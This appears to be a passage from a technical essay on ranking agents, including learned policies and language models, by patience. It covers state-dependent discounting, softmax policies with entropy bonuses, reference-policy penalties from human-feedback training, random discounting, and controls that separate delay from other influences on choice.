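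In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the high path 50 and on the middle path 0. No fixed discount factor fits these values together with plausible values for jumping down at various times. With a factor of 0.9, the rewards that explain the best routes give staying high forever a value of −30 and staying in the middle a value of −20, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the high one.

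An observer who watches only what the agent does would never notice that its discounting depends on the state. Pitis proves that, for any fixed discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some reward function gives the same optimal policy and optimal values as the state-dependent model. The two models disagree only about routes the agent would not choose freely. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to block the best route and see which of the remaining ones the agent takes.

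The obvious ranking would call Ann more patient than Ben if her discount factor is at least as high as his in every state and for every action. This works if both rewards lie on the same route. The product of Ann's discount factors between the two rewards is then at least as high as Ben's, so with linear utility she waits for the later reward whenever he does.

An agent whose discount factor is lower everywhere than another's can still be the one that waits if the rewards lie on different routes. Suppose two agents can each collect 100 in one step by crossing a bridge, or 110 in two steps by road. Ann's discount factor is 0.9 everywhere, and Ben's is 0.5 on the bridge and 0.85 for each step on the road. Ann values the options at 90 and 89.1, so she takes the bridge. Ben values them at 50 and 79.5, so he waits for the 110. His factor is so low on the bridge that he accepts a delay to avoid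 it. A test of patience should therefore send both agents along the same route and let them choose only where along it to collect.

### When choices depend on history

A policy with memory may respond to the same offer differently after different experiences. It might wait for 120 if the last promised reward arrived, and take 100 now if it didn't. Pitis assumes that preferences don't depend on time or history, and shows how to satisfy this assumption for an agent whose preferences do. Two histories count as equivalent if they end in the same state and the agent ranks all future plans the same way after either one. Each class of equivalent histories becomes one internal state, and preferences depend only on that state.

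The construction makes the agent's preferences well defined, but the agent can still be hard to rank. There may be infinitely many internal states even if the environment has only a few, and Ann's classes need not match Ben's. An experimenter can run fresh copies of both agents through the same history and then make them the same offer. If Ann is more patient after every history tested, her ranking above Ben does not depend on which of those histories is used. If the order changes, as it might when only one of them loses trust after a broken promise, the experimenter should report the history along with the ranking.

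### Random policies

Many learned policies choose actions at random, with better actions more likely. No theorem appears to rank learned policies by patience. The nearest results either describe the form of a random policy or rank agents whose randomness has one particular source.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives axioms for the most common form, the softmax policy, which picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the action's value, and a higher β makes the agent choose the best action more reliably. One axiom requires the ratio of two actions' probabilities to depend only on the difference between their values. Another ties an action's probability to how much the agent would lose if the action were removed. These two axioms, together with expected utility over fixed plans, consistency over time and the condition that better actions are more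 likely, hold exactly when the policy is softmax and the agent puts a bonus on having a choice. The bonus is 1/β times the entropy of the agent's choice, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across actions.

This bonus can look like patience. Suppose an agent with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 can take 10 now or wait for 10 next period. If there is one way to collect the later reward, waiting is worth 9 and the agent waits 27 per cent of the time. If there are four equally good ways, the choice next period is worth 10 + ln 4, or 11.39. Waiting is then worth 10.25, and the agent waits 56 per cent of the time, although the rewards and dates are the same. Both options should therefore offer the same number of ways to collect the reward.

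Language models raise a related problem because they can word one answer in many ways. Pitis describes a model that chooses among eleven equally valuable responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. A softmax policy gives the ten paraphrases 91 per cent of the probability. If they all meant "I'll wait", the model would seem to prefer waiting. Having the model answer with one of two fixed labels avoids this.

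Training from human feedback usually adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. The log odds between two answers are then β times the difference in value, plus the log odds under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy favours the earlier option three to one, β is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The later option must be worth ln 3/0.1, or about 11, more than the earlier one to be chosen half the time. The agent then needs 123.3 next period to give up 100 now, instead of the 111.1 that discounting alone would require. For 1,000 now it needs 1,123, so the premium falls from 23 to 12 per cent. A premium that shrinks like this as the stakes grow may reflect the reference policy's preference more than any attitude to delay.

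One fallback is to rank agents by how often they wait, but this can misrank softmax policies, the same problem that Apesteguia and Ballester found with random errors. When two agents with linear utility and β = 0.1 choose between 100 at delay 5 and 120 at delay 6, the agent with a discount factor of 0.7 waits 43 per cent of the time and the agent with a factor of 0.5 waits 47 per cent of the time, although the first needs only 142.9 at delay 6 to be indifferent and the second needs 200.

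Choice probabilities are more informative if the randomness lies in the discounting. *Random Intertemporal Choice* (Lu and Saito, 2018) studies agents that draw a discount function at random for each choice but keep the same utility function. It calls one agent stochastically more patient than another if the first is always at least as likely to choose the stream that gives less at one date and more at a later one. The amounts are set in each agent's own utility, so the two agents may have different tastes. The first agent is stochastically more patient exactly when, for any two dates and any threshold, it is at least as likely as the second to draw a discount function whose ratio of later weight to earlier weight exceeds the threshold.

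Even then, a ranking based on two dates no longer covers whole plans. Lu and Saito give a counterexample, in which each agent draws one of two discount functions with equal probability:

| | Weights in one draw | Weights in the other | Chooses (0, 1, 1) over (1.25, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patient agent | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0 | Never |
| Less patient agent | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0.5 | Half the time |

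The first agent is stochastically more patient, but it never makes the investment because the two later rewards are worth only 1 in total under every function it draws. The second agent draws its high weights together, and the rewards are then worth 1.5. For random policies, we therefore have to test investments with several returns directly rather than infer the answer from pairs of dates.

Random discounting can also distort how an agent's impatience appears to change with delay. In *Variable time preference*, He, Golman and Bhatia show that exponential discounting with a variable discount factor can account for decreasing impatience, which researchers usually take as evidence against exponential discounting.

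### Ranking on a stated set of tasks

If a policy fails several of these tests, we can still compare it with another policy on a fixed list of tasks, such as the 27 questions of the Kirby questionnaire. Ann ranks above Ben on the list if she waits in every task where he does and in at least one where he doesn't. This comparison requires only a clear choice in each task, so it works even if the choices violate transitivity, continuity or separability.

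The result does not extend to other tasks unless we add assumptions. A short list of tasks can also produce a ranking by accident. If two agents each settled every task by tossing a coin once and sticking to the result, the chance that one of the two would wait on every task where the other did is 72 per cent with three tasks, 11 per cent with ten and 0.6 per cent with twenty. An evaluator should fix the list before seeing any results and hold some tasks back. A ranking is more trustworthy if it predicts which agent waits on those held-back tasks than if it only describes the tasks used to find it.

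The list has to vary the amounts, dates, baselines and wording to support a general claim about the agents, but more variation will make the agents incomparable more often.

### Ranking at each date

Some agents change over time, like the planner whose discounting weakened with age. We can rank such agents separately at each date. Benoît and Ok do something similar in the tree-cutting problem, where they treat the agent in each period as a different player with its own preferences.

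Lu and Saito give each date its own set of choice probabilities and propose a test of whether those probabilities are consistent across dates. The agent chooses in period 0, and again in period 5, between the same two streams, which begin in period 10, with nothing arriving in between. A dynamically consistent agent chooses each stream with the same probability both times. Agents that draw an exponential discount function at random pass the test if the distribution they draw from stays the same, but agents that draw functions of other shapes may fail.

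If Ann is more patient than Ben at every date, she will wait whenever he does in any single choice that leaves no later decisions. She may still stop sooner than he does in a problem with a series of choices, as the tree-cutting example showed, unless the conditions on foresight and present bias also hold.

### Should we call this patience?

The argument for calling Ben "more delay averse" is that the term already covers a wish to make up for a lean period. On the baseline (0, 10), Ben has nothing now and plenty next period, so his refusal to wait is hard to tell apart from that wish. If a separable agent with curved utility can count as delay averse on such a baseline, it would be arbitrary to exclude Ben just because his formula contains a product.

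The objection is that a ranking can be well defined and still have nothing to do with time. An agent that always picks the second option will "wait" in every task where the later reward comes second. An agent that gives little weight to what follows the bridge may expect to be destroyed there, which is a belief about danger. A policy with four doors to its later reward may choose that reward because of the doors. In each case, the ordering correctly records which agent waited, but the choices don't show that patience or impatience was the reason.

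A control can often show whether a difference between two agents is due to delay. We keep the amounts, the wording and the order of the options, but give both rewards the same date. Any difference that remains can't be due to delay. We then restore the delay and lengthen it in steps. If Ann and Ben choose alike in the control, and Ben switches to the earlier reward at a shorter delay than Ann, we can reasonably call Ann more patient on those tasks, even if neither has a discount function. If the difference is just as large when both rewards arrive together, it is more accurate to report only that Ann picked the larger amount more often.
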